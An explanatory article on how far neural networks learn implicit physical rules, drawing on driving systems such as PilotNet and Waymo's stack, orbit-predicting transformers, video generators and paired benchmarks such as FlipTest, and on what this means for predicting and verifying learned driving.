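# Limits of neural networks at implicit physical reasoning, and how far learned driving systems can be predicted and verified

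## How neural networks drive and what implicit physical reasoning is

In a learned driving system, a trained neural network chooses, or largely shapes, steering, braking and acceleration. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called weights, and training means adjusting the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. For driving, most of the examples are recordings of people driving. The motion in those recordings obeys the laws of physics, but nobody writes the laws into the data. How far a network learns them from the recordings is an open question, and it matters to anyone who has to predict what such a car will do or decide whether it may carry passengers.

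### One camera frame through a steering network

PilotNet, which the chip company NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016, is small enough to trace from input to output. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with about 250,000 adjustable numbers. Thirty times a second, it receives a picture from a camera behind the windscreen and returns a single number, 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the turn the car should make. The network returns 1/r instead of r because r is infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive).

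The picture also enters as numbers. Early versions used a patch 209 pixels wide and 65 high (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*). With three colour values per pixel, that makes 40,755 numbers. At this resolution the full moon would be two pixels wide. After a fixed rescaling step, each unit in the first trained layer takes a five-by-five-pixel square, multiplies its 75 values by 75 weights, and adds the products and a constant. In most networks of this kind, the sum then goes through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a white stripe on dark asphalt gives a sum of 3.2 and bare asphalt gives −1.1, the ReLU outputs 3.2 for the stripe and 0 for the asphalt, so the unit is active only where there is a stripe.

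The network applies the same weights across the whole picture, and four more layers repeat the operation, each on the previous layer's results. Three final layers combine everything into one weighted sum, without a ReLU because a left turn needs a negative number. An output of 0.02 means a right turn with a radius of 50 metres. No separate stage finds lanes or cars, and Bojarski and colleagues could not draw a clean line between the part of the network that extracts features and the part that steers. PilotNet did not brake, and in the first road tests the car's adaptive cruise control controlled the speed.

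### Training by imitation

NVIDIA trained the 2016 network on pictures from about 72 hours of driving, each paired with the human driver's steering at that moment. The training procedure minimises a loss, here the mean squared error, which is the average of (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the network's steering number and y is the human's. If the driver steers left around a parked van, with y = −0.02, and the network returns −0.005, the squared error is 0.000225, and the procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The loss depends only on the two steering numbers, so any computation that gets from the pixels to −0.02 scores equally well, whether or not it takes into account that the van is solid and heavy or that its door may be about to open.

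Imitation is also limited because careful drivers rarely show how to get out of trouble. Their recordings contain few frames of a car drifting towards the verge, and a network trained only on them slowly drifts off the road. To correct this, NVIDIA generated shifted and rotated views of each scene and paired them with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. An early test robot trained only on sideways shifts left its path after a few tens of metres, but stayed on it once the team added rotations. Someone who understood where the path went would not have needed separate examples of rotation. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* warns that plain imitation can also teach a network bad habits, such as ignoring stop signs, if the drivers in the data had them.

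Even so, in 2016 PilotNet steered about 98% of the time on a typical local trip, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads.

### Designs in use in 2026

An end-to-end model such as PilotNet is one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, that maps sensor data to a planned path or control command. In the older, modular approach, one component detects cars and pedestrians, another locates the vehicle on a map, a planner chooses a path using hand-written rules, and a controller follows it. The open-source driving software Autoware 2.0.0 still works this way by default, although some of its components, such as those that find objects in laser scans, contain neural networks. An engineer can stop a modular system between stages and check whether a pedestrian is on the list of detected objects.

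End-to-end models have since reached public roads. Tesla switched its driver-assistance software to one with version 12, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, and the British company Wayve (2026) has launched supervised rides in London through Uber. These models now usually output a path instead of a steering angle. NVIDIA made this change to PilotNet because the same angle produces different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the slope, and a separate controller can account for those factors.

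The newest designs build on a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), released in August, joins a vision-language model of 32 billion weights to a smaller network that generates the path. It takes video from several cameras, writes out a reason for its decision and returns 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA tested it on a data-centre processor. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), the company plans to compress it to about two billion weights for use in cars and run it beside a conventional stack, with a further layer choosing between the two paths.

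Waymo, the robotaxi company with more than 200 million driverless miles, mixes all of these. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast module that fuses camera, laser and radar data, and a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Waymo trains the whole chain together, but the system also produces explicit lists of objects that engineers and software can check. A separate layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) goes further and rejects purely end-to-end driving as a "black box". Waymo has an interest in that conclusion. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry reward its long head start over end-to-end rivals such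 as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi.

### Physical rules that nobody states

Implicit physical reasoning means acting correctly on a physical rule or constraint that neither the input nor the training signal states. A network doesn't have to infer a rule that engineers have written into the software. Waymo's checking layer contains such rules, and Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes core safety principles that the company encodes so that no network has to learn them. Without such rules, networks can make mistakes no person would. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists confident detections of pedestrians or cars floating in mid-air among the known faults of driving perception.

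A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. No camera frame shows this relationship. The gaps that drivers leave reflect it only roughly, and only at the speeds they drove. A network trained on recordings of town traffic could fit them well by keeping a gap proportional to speed, and the error would become large only on a motorway.

A sofa or a brick wall blocks a lane just as a stopped car does, but both are very rare in driving recordings, which contain plenty of stopped cars and traffic cones. A network could therefore learn to stop for the shapes of cars and cones, and handle nearly every blockage in its data, without representing the fact that cars cannot pass through solid matter. Some evidence suggests that networks learn something more general. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski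 and colleagues (2017) found that a half-hidden construction vehicle was among the image regions that most influenced PilotNet's steering, though to their knowledge no such vehicle had appeared in training. This influence does not establish that PilotNet would avoid the vehicle. Closed lanes also still cause trouble. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the state imposed the ban in November 2026, although an incursion alone does not reveal which part of a system failed.

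A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van still exists and may step out. The original PilotNet could not have handled this case under any training. It received one frame at a time and gave identical outputs for identical pixels, and a street where someone has just gone behind the van can look exactly like a street where nobody did. A network needs some form of memory to tell the two apart. Alpamayo 2 Super takes four frames per camera, so it can use the sight of the pedestrian only while one of those frames still shows her. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, who explains the company's fast module with an object that "appears from behind a parked car". A quick reaction at that moment is very valuable, but acting on the rule that hidden people still exist would mean slowing down earlier,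 while the van still hides her.

The definition requires correct action. This matters because driving models now also produce text, and a model that writes "a pedestrian may emerge" but keeps its speed does not meet the definition. Written explanations also make it harder to say which reasoning is implicit. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super on roughly 3.7 million explanations that link driving decisions to their causes, and any physical rule stated in those explanations is no longer implicit for this model.

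### Rules, shortcuts and paired tests

In all these cases the network may learn the rule, or it may learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason the answer is right. If a rule R and a shortcut S give the same output for every training example, they have the same training loss, and they also get the same score on any test where their outputs agree. Finding out which one the network has learned requires an input for which R and S give different outputs, so more data of the same kind does not help.

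NVIDIA's engineers also encountered a shortcut in 2019. The software that generated their shifted views assumed flat ground, so it skewed lampposts and trees by an amount that depended on the size of the shift. The correct steering also depended on the size of the shift, so a network could infer it from the skew while using little information from the road. The team's simulator used the same software to redraw the scene as the car moved, so the shortcut worked there too. Simulator scores kept rising while driving on real roads became less stable. The first clue was that networks trained only to keep their lane performed perfect lane changes in the simulator, in clips where the human driver had changed lanes.

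To check, the team recorded the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey twice, driving once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that steers by the road should settle in the middle of the lane both times, while one that steers by the skew should follow the human. This is a paired test, which uses two nearly identical cases that differ in one fact to check whether the answer changes when, and only when, it should. The score was essentially the share of the driver's offset that reappeared in the network's path, so a network that strayed half a metre when the driver strayed a metre scored 50%. Networks trained to copy the human's path often scored above that. When the engineers made the lane centre the target instead, scores fell below 5% and the cars drove well on the road. Networks exploited such traces even in synthetic images of a perfectly flat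 world, through pixel-level effects too faint for people to see, so the engineers could not have found the problem by inspecting the images.

The right answer was the same in both parkway recordings, but in other pairs it differs. In the 2017 experiment, Bojarski and colleagues moved only the image regions that seemed to determine PilotNet's steering, and the steering shifted almost as much as when they moved the whole image. Moving only the background had much less effect. This is good evidence about which parts of the image determine the steering. To test a physical rule, the pair has to differ in a physical fact, such as whether there is a sofa in the lane.

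### Distribution shift and closed-loop testing

A shortcut is most likely to give different results from the rule under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a network encountered in training and those it encounters in use. The difference can be slight. In December 2016 NVIDIA prepared a PilotNet car for a demonstration in Las Vegas by training it on the demonstration course in rainy weather. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane when the fencing and banners around the course changed. Retraining with new pictures fixed both problems, and hundreds of visitors rode in the cars.

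A driving network's own errors also cause distribution shift. A small steering error puts the car slightly off centre, so the next frame resembles the training data a little less and the next error may be larger. An open-loop test doesn't detect this because it only compares the network's output with a recording. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super this way on 1,434 difficult samples, and the closest of six proposed paths was on average 0.911 metres from the recorded path over 6.4 seconds. The test doesn't show what would have happened if the car had followed one of the other five.

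In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it sees next. PilotNet's first simulator redrew each video frame to show the view from where the network had steered the virtual car, and put the car back on course once it had strayed more than a metre. The other traffic moved as recorded, regardless of what the car did. Waymo considers such unresponsive traffic a serious defect and makes its own simulated traffic respond to the car. A closed-loop test is still only as reliable as its simulator, and the 2019 shortcut passed one with rising scores.

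### Knowledge, foreseeability and safety

Arguments about learned driving systems often treat three separate questions as one: whether the network has learned a rule, whether anyone can predict its output, and whether anyone can show that it is safe. For driving purposes, a network has learned a rule if it acts on the rule when a shortcut would give a different answer. Well-chosen paired tests can provide evidence of this.

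Anyone can find a network's output for a single image by running the network, but it is hard to predict the output for images nobody has run. If each of PilotNet's 40,755 input values can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has about 98,000 digits. Reading the weights helps little. In their 2020 review, Bojarski and colleagues accept that the workings of large networks exceed human comprehension, and regard this as a trade-off for high performance. A network's predictability is also separate from what it has learned. A network that always returns zero is perfectly predictable but has learned nothing about roads, while one that had mastered stopping distances might still respond to an unfamiliar shadow in a way its builders did not expect.

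Safety is a property of the whole vehicle in stated conditions, and safety standards ask for evidence of it that outsiders can examine. A planner with no grasp of physics might be safe enough if a simpler component reliably vetoed its dangerous paths, and even an excellent grasp might not be enough if fog blinded the cameras. Autoware's developers say learned driving is hard to validate because it is hard to find out what the network has learned. That difficulty applies to evidence from examining the network, but testers can also count failures. By 2020 PilotNet was covering about 500 kilometres of highway between human takeovers. This figure measures how often the car got into trouble on such roads, but it doesn't show which physical rules, if any, the network had learned.

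## Networks trained on simple physical systems

Researchers who simulate a solar system or a few bouncing balls choose the physical law and generate the training data from it, so they know what the network should learn and which situations it was trained on. They can then check whether its outputs follow the law in cases the data did not include. For a driving network, nobody can list every rule it should have learned or say exactly which situations its recordings contained.

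### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions precisely. Isaac Newton later found the force that produces the ellipses, and his law also answered questions that Kepler's geometry could not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns the force that produces them.

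A transformer with 109 million weights, the type of network behind today's language models, learned to predict the motion of planets from 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had a sun and up to ten planets, whose positions were recorded at regular intervals. The training data divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of bin numbers, and the network learned to predict the next numbers in the sequence. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all the variation in the true values. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position.

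The team then fine-tuned the network, training it further to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the planets of our solar system, the team supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the force poorly at the rest.

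In a larger version with 10,000 simulated systems, the network had to output only the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on the results for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not contain the distance at all. The network's predictions therefore did not follow any single law, and certainly not Newton's. The five formulas are not evidence that the network contained five laws of gravity, because a symbolic regression returns its best formula even when the numbers follow none.

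A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so no network could calculate the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay constant within an orbit, so the network only had to find how the force depends on distance. As a control, they used a very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the answer from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, did no better than the first and gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

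### How the inductive bias probe works

The force test checks a single quantity, but Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency, produced by its design and training, to favour some rules over others when several fit the data. Many rules always fit a small dataset, so the way a network fills in the missing cases reveals its bias.

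The probe tests whether a network sorts its inputs by state, meaning the facts that determine everything that happens next. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The testers create 100 small datasets in which the output is an arbitrary function of the state, and fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each. They then run all 100 copies on the same new inputs and compare the outputs for pairs of inputs. If the network sorts its inputs by state, each copy should give the same output for two inputs with the same state, and often different outputs for two inputs with different states.

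When there are finitely many states and the output is 0 or 1, two numbers capture this. Write m(x) for a copy's output on input x, and φ(x) for the state of x:

- respecting state: the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)
- distinguishing state: one minus the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

A network that gives the same output for everything scores perfectly on respecting state and zero on distinguishing it, so testers need both measures. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the probe compares the network with an "oracle" that receives the state directly. The orbit transformer differed greatly from the oracle, often giving similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

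An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead tend to group situations by what can come next. After training on game transcripts, the networks almost always predicted a legal move. When fine-tuned to output the board, one network often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. The networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves, which is all that predicting the next legal move requires. By the same logic, a network that copies a driver's next steering command only has to distinguish situations in which drivers steer differently.

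To use the probe, testers have to specify the state in advance, which is easy for two bodies in space but much harder for a street.

### Bins, noise and the length of the context

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the transformer represents the bins. Each bin is represented by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at the start of training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but their initial numbers don't reflect this, so the transformer has to learn it from the orbits.

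Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to examine the weights that Vafa's team had released. A linear probe is a weighted sum fitted to recover a known quantity from a network's internal numbers. This one recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. The network had learned the rough layout of space, but the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate distances, let alone 1/r².

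In small experiments with simple oscillations, the map improved with more training data and worsened with more bins. Its shortfall followed 1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training positions. Doubling the bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to offset this.

The simplest remedy is to drop the bins and enter the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this, but it worked less well. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because the network's predictions become its next inputs, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Bins limit these errors because every prediction has to land in one of them. Liu's team solved the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict from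 slightly wrong histories. NVIDIA had used shifted camera views for much the same purpose with PilotNet. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size the team tried.

Even this network did not calculate forces very precisely. It received up to 100 past positions as context, and linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues conclude that it worked as Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve. When they cut the context to the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9.

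Newton's law explains why two positions make such a difference. Over a short time step Δt, a planet moves approximately according to

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(before) + aΔt², with a = −GM r/|r|³,

where r is now the planet's position as seen from the sun, |r| its distance and M the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the third adds the pull of gravity. Two positions are enough for this formula but give the network no long curve to fit, so to predict well it has to compute something equivalent to the third term.

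The failure was therefore not inherent to transformers. But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, and they tested for force because they knew it was the answer. They acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for. Their fix also relied on giving all orbits the same value of GM, while in Vafa's data the sun's mass varied by a factor of ten. Two positions cannot reveal that mass, because gravity shows only as a change in motion, which takes at least three positions to see. A linear probe also shows only that a quantity can be read out of a network, not that the network's predictions depend on it.

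Over longer stretches, the network that fitted ellipses predicted positions more accurately than the one that represented forces, because a long history averages out noise. A developer who selected networks only by prediction error would therefore have kept the one that fitted ellipses.

### Video generators outside their training range

The orbit networks received exact coordinates, but Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) gave their networks only video in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. A world model predicts how a scene will develop, and some developers hope video generators will become world models for robots and cars. Kang and colleagues trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture or video step by step, on videos from a two-dimensional simulator. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. The model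 received the first three frames, enough to determine the speeds, and generated the rest.

Within the range of speeds and sizes in the training data, the models were almost perfect. For constant motion, a model with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012, of which the measuring method alone accounted for 0.010. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, and a larger model did no better. More data did not reliably help either. A model with about 90 million weights had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

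When the team trained a model only on balls with speeds from 2.5 to 4 and then showed it slower ones, the balls in its predictions tended to speed up towards the training range. When they added mirror-image videos to the training data, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction. The model broke the law of constant motion, one of the simplest physical laws, by imitating the training videos that looked most similar.

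Kang and colleagues also tested which features the models used to match new cases to training examples. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square and a red square into a red ball in all 1,400 test cases. By comparing pairs of features in this way, they found that the models matched cases by colour first, then by size, speed and finally shape. A similar ranking could matter a great deal in a driving network, because an obstacle's colour does not affect whether a car can pass through it.

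Gaps inside the training range caused less trouble. When the data contained only very slow and very fast balls, the models skewed medium speeds towards slow or fast, but they predicted them correctly once the gap was narrow enough. In collisions, they predicted unfamiliar combinations of speeds well as long as the training data surrounded those combinations.

The models also did better when trained on more varied videos. In a second experiment, each video combined four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, and the team tested the models on combinations left out of training. Human judges found 67% of the generated videos physically implausible when the training set had 6 combinations, and 10% when it had 60. The larger set also contained ten times as many videos, so this experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of volume. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to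 Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) separates the two for still images, and reports that the number of distinct combinations matters more than the size of the dataset. It also confirms that models are weak outside the training range, reporting that their control of size and position got worse within a few pixels of the range's edge.

Kang's models were small compared with commercial video generators, and they were trained only on simulated shapes. The results are strong evidence that a model that imitates its training examples will not learn the underlying physical law just from more data of the same kind, but they do not show what a much larger model could learn from far more varied video.

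### Networks built from objects and pairs

Some networks do carry physical rules over to new situations, and the best-known examples have some of the physical structure built into their design. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues introduced one such design in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (2016). An interaction network receives a list of objects with their properties, such as position, velocity and mass, and a list of which objects affect which. It uses one small network, with the same weights for every listed pair, to calculate the effect of one object on the other. It then adds up the effects on each object, and a second small network uses the sum to predict how that object will move.

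Interaction networks can accurately simulate systems with more or fewer objects than they saw in training, because adding a seventh ball to a scene with six only means running the same small network on more pairs. Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues extended the idea to water, sand and other materials in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020), treating each material as particles that affect their neighbours. Their simulator learned from single time steps but worked over thousands, and with at least ten times as many particles as in training. As with Liu's orbits, noise in the training data was important for staying accurate for so long.

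This success depends on the designers supplying the division of the scene into objects, the assumption that effects act between pairs and add up, and the values for position and velocity. A camera image contains none of these directly. The learned model transfers to new numbers and arrangements of objects. For unfamiliar speeds or distances, however, the small network inside it has the same limits as any other, including the proven tendency of ReLU networks to approach straight lines far from their training data.

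Graph networks have recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits. In a 2023 study cited by Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into the network, and their method inferred the form of the force law and the masses of the planets and moons from the orbits.

### Video models and impossible events

The strongest evidence that networks can learn physical rules without such help comes from V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta. These models train on ordinary, unlabeled videos with part of each video hidden. One network, the encoder, turns video into a more abstract list of numbers, and a second network predicts these numbers for the hidden part rather than its pixels.

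Psychologists test infants by showing them a possible and an impossible event and measuring which one they look at longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the same idea to V-JEPA. They measured the difference between the predicted and the actual numbers, which researchers call "surprise", and checked whether it was larger for the impossible video in a pair, such as one where a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. Surprise was larger for the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, where guessing gives 50%. On two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel, the figures were 66% and 62%.

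V-JEPA had no objects or physical laws built into it. Predicting abstract numbers was the important design choice, since a comparable model that predicted pixels scored close to chance. Training on only 128 hours of video was enough to score above 70% on every property tested in IntPhys. But V-JEPA was close to chance on collisions and on solidity, the rule that one object cannot pass through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may have been too rare in the training videos. The scores are also best cases, because the team chose the context length that gave the highest score for each property.

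This success did not extend to more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with detailed surroundings, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Its videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls along a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or goes straight on. Going straight on is impossible only when the brick is there, so a model cannot judge the video from the ball's motion alone. V-JEPA scored about 54% and its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, while people scored 96.4%. More training video does not seem to close the gap. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on between 128 hours and more than a million hours of video, and all scored between 50% and 54%.

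The result depends partly on how researchers extract information from the model. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) trained small additional networks, called readouts, to judge IntPhys 2 videos from a model's internal activations. For V-JEPA 2, a simple linear readout got 41% right, and one that could compare moments in time got 78%. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test set had only 51 items, so the exact figures are uncertain. Video generators also contain more information than their output shows. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) used one generator's internal activations to tell plausible from implausible videos with 81% accuracy on the older benchmarks, although such generators still produce videos that break physical laws. In both studies, the accuracy came partly from training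 the readout on labelled examples, and information that a driving network contains but does not use would not help a car brake.

It is also not entirely clear what "surprise" measures. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared the error over the whole picture with the error where the impossible event occurred. For one small V-JEPA model partway through training, the two measures gave different results on 28.7% of the pairs. Some of the model's correct answers therefore came from differences elsewhere in the scene.

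*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) describes a more direct test. In simulated clips, a ball fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopped at the level of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the opening. V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, in both settings. The model therefore appeared to detect the violation over the opening, but on the platform its error was lower when the ball fell through, which is impossible. The paper also tested whether an error threshold, set on separate examples, could flag impossible events. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically normal clips, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform and stayed there.

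## Paired tests of large video and language models

Kang's experiments left open what larger video generators learn from more varied video. Developers use large video generators as driving simulators, and some driving systems, including Alpamayo 2 Super, contain a vision-language model. Several paired tests from 2026 cover both kinds of model, but they use tabletop objects and everyday errands instead of roads.

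### How FlipTest works

A box that overhangs a desk by slightly less than half its width stays put, and one that overhangs by slightly more falls. Pictures of the two look almost identical. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, built a benchmark called FlipTest from such cases. It tests whether a video generator's prediction changes when a small difference in the scene alters what happens next.

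Each scene has a state s and a margin m(s), which measures how far the scene is from its tipping point. For the box, the margin is the distance of its centre of mass beyond the edge of the desk. The outcome y is

y(s) = 1 if m(s) > 0, and y(s) = 0 otherwise,

where 1 means that the box falls. In one pair, the centre of mass of a 20 cm cube is 2.9 cm inside the edge in one picture (m = −2.9 cm, so y = 0) and 2.9 cm beyond it in the other (m = +2.9 cm, so y = 1). The camera and everything else stay the same. Other tasks have other margins. A block on a slope with a friction coefficient of 0.5, for example, begins to slide at a tilt of arctan 0.5, or about 26.6 degrees, so its margin is the tilt minus 26.6 degrees.

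The video model receives one picture and a text that names the possible outcomes but not the rule that decides between them. It then generates a video. Two AI models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, separately judge which outcome the video shows, whether or not it is realistic. FlipTest has three levels:

- Level 1 has 300 pairs, half from 10 simulated tasks and half from 15 real-world tasks. A model solves a pair only if it gets both pictures right.
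- Level 2 has groups of four evenly spaced states with margins of −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ, where δ is a small distance. Only the middle step crosses the tipping point, so a model that tracks the state should change its prediction there and nowhere else.
- Level 3 has 30 states per scene, spread across the tipping point, which show where and how sharply the prediction switches.

A model that guesses at random gets each picture right half the time, so it solves 25% of the pairs. A model that predicts the same future for both pictures is always wrong about one of them, so it solves no pairs, even though half of its individual predictions are correct. A score below 25% is therefore a sign that a model's predictions hardly vary within a pair. It does not mean that the model does worse than chance on single pictures.

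### Results for 11 video models

The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the real-world pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. No model exceeded 5.3% on the simulated pairs, and the only other model above 25% on the real-world pairs was MiniMax-H3, at 25.3%. Size and specialisation made little difference. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super, a large model intended for robots and other machines, averaged 13.7%, while the general-purpose model Wan2.2 averaged 14.0% both with and without extra training in reasoning.

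Comparing the models with guessing is slightly unfair, because a guess is always clear, whereas a generated video can be impossible to score, for instance if the box splits in two or flies upwards. Luo and colleagues counted a pair as unsolved if either video was unclear or the judges disagreed, arguing that a model used for planning has to produce a clear outcome. For Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, this affected 38 of the 150 simulated pairs. Without such pairs, every model still scores about 10% or less in simulation, but on real-world scenes five models exceed the 25% expected from guessing, and the best reaches 34%. The claim that video models do worse than chance therefore holds for the simulated scenes, but not for the better models on real-world scenes.

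Together, the 11 models gave both pictures the same outcome in 89% of the clearly judged simulated pairs and 72% of the real-world ones. In the remaining simulated pairs, they assigned the two outcomes correctly 60 times and the wrong way round 42 times, which is not much better than chance. In the remaining real-world pairs, they were right 307 times and wrong 55 times, so something in those pictures often pushed the prediction in the right direction.

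Luo and colleagues attribute this to familiar visual cues, such as a ring that is plainly wider than its post. The results for individual tasks fit this explanation. On average, the models solved 52.7% of the pairs that test whether one cup fits inside another, but only 4.5% of those in which an object lies near the edge of a table. However, the relative size of two cups does help determine whether one fits inside the other, so these successes may reflect coarse perception and not only a shortcut.

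On Level 2, the models changed their predictions about as often on the outer steps as on the middle one. The difference between the two rates ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and zero was within the margin of error for every model. Luo and colleagues ran Level 3 on three of the video models. The share of videos in which the event happened was at most 0.06 higher beyond the tipping point than before it, and it stayed flat even at the ends of the range, where the right answer is easiest to see. This rules out the more favorable explanation that the models have learned the rule but put the tipping point in slightly the wrong place.

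### Where the prediction goes wrong

To show correctly what happens next, a video model has to measure the scene, apply the physics and draw the result. Luo and colleagues gave the same pictures to other AI systems to find out which of these steps fails.

The vision-language model Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its answer on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and on 15% of those that did not, so the pictures contain the information needed to decide. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, solved 87.3% of the real-world pairs by answering directly. However, only 38% of its answers on the Level 3 pictures were right close to the tipping point, because its errors tended in one direction. For example, it wrongly judged that 42 resting blocks would slide.

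When Luo and colleagues let Gemini 4 Argon write and run code to measure the picture, it solved 93.3% of the real-world pairs and got all but three of the 480 Level 3 pictures right. This took about ten minutes per picture. The physics was easy once the model had measured the scene. In another version, the model also built a physics simulation of each scene, but running it changed only 4 of 761 answers.

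Not every vision-language model does this well. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier generation of models on questions about balance, levers and inertia. Their accuracy ranged from 25%, about the level of guessing, to 85%.

To test the drawing step, Luo and colleagues stated the correct outcome in the prompt. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, the best model, then solved 73.7% of the pairs instead of 18.3%, but still failed more than a quarter of them. Only one judge scored the new videos, which inflates the score slightly. Using that judge alone would have raised the model's original score on real-world scenes from 31.3% to 34.7%, far less than the gain from stating the outcome.

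Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly because they do not extract from the picture the state that determines the outcome. Their evidence shows that the picture contains this information and that other networks can extract it, but not where the video model loses it. Esmati and colleagues could tell plausible from implausible videos using a generator's internal activations, so a video model might also represent the overhang without using it. The generated video would then be just as wrong, but better perception would not fix it.

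*Apple-π* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that perception explains the whole failure. The benchmark prints the masses, speeds and angles on the first frame, so the model does not have to measure them. The reasoning-trained version of Wan2.2 scored 0.923 out of 1 for reproducing the printed numbers, but 0.201 for generating the motion that follows from them. The best video model, Seedance 2.0, scored 0.473 overall and 0.315 for motion. Copying a printed number takes little understanding, and comparing the whole motion with the physical law is a much stricter test than asking whether a box falls. Still, physics that was easy for a language model with measuring tools may not be easy for a video model.

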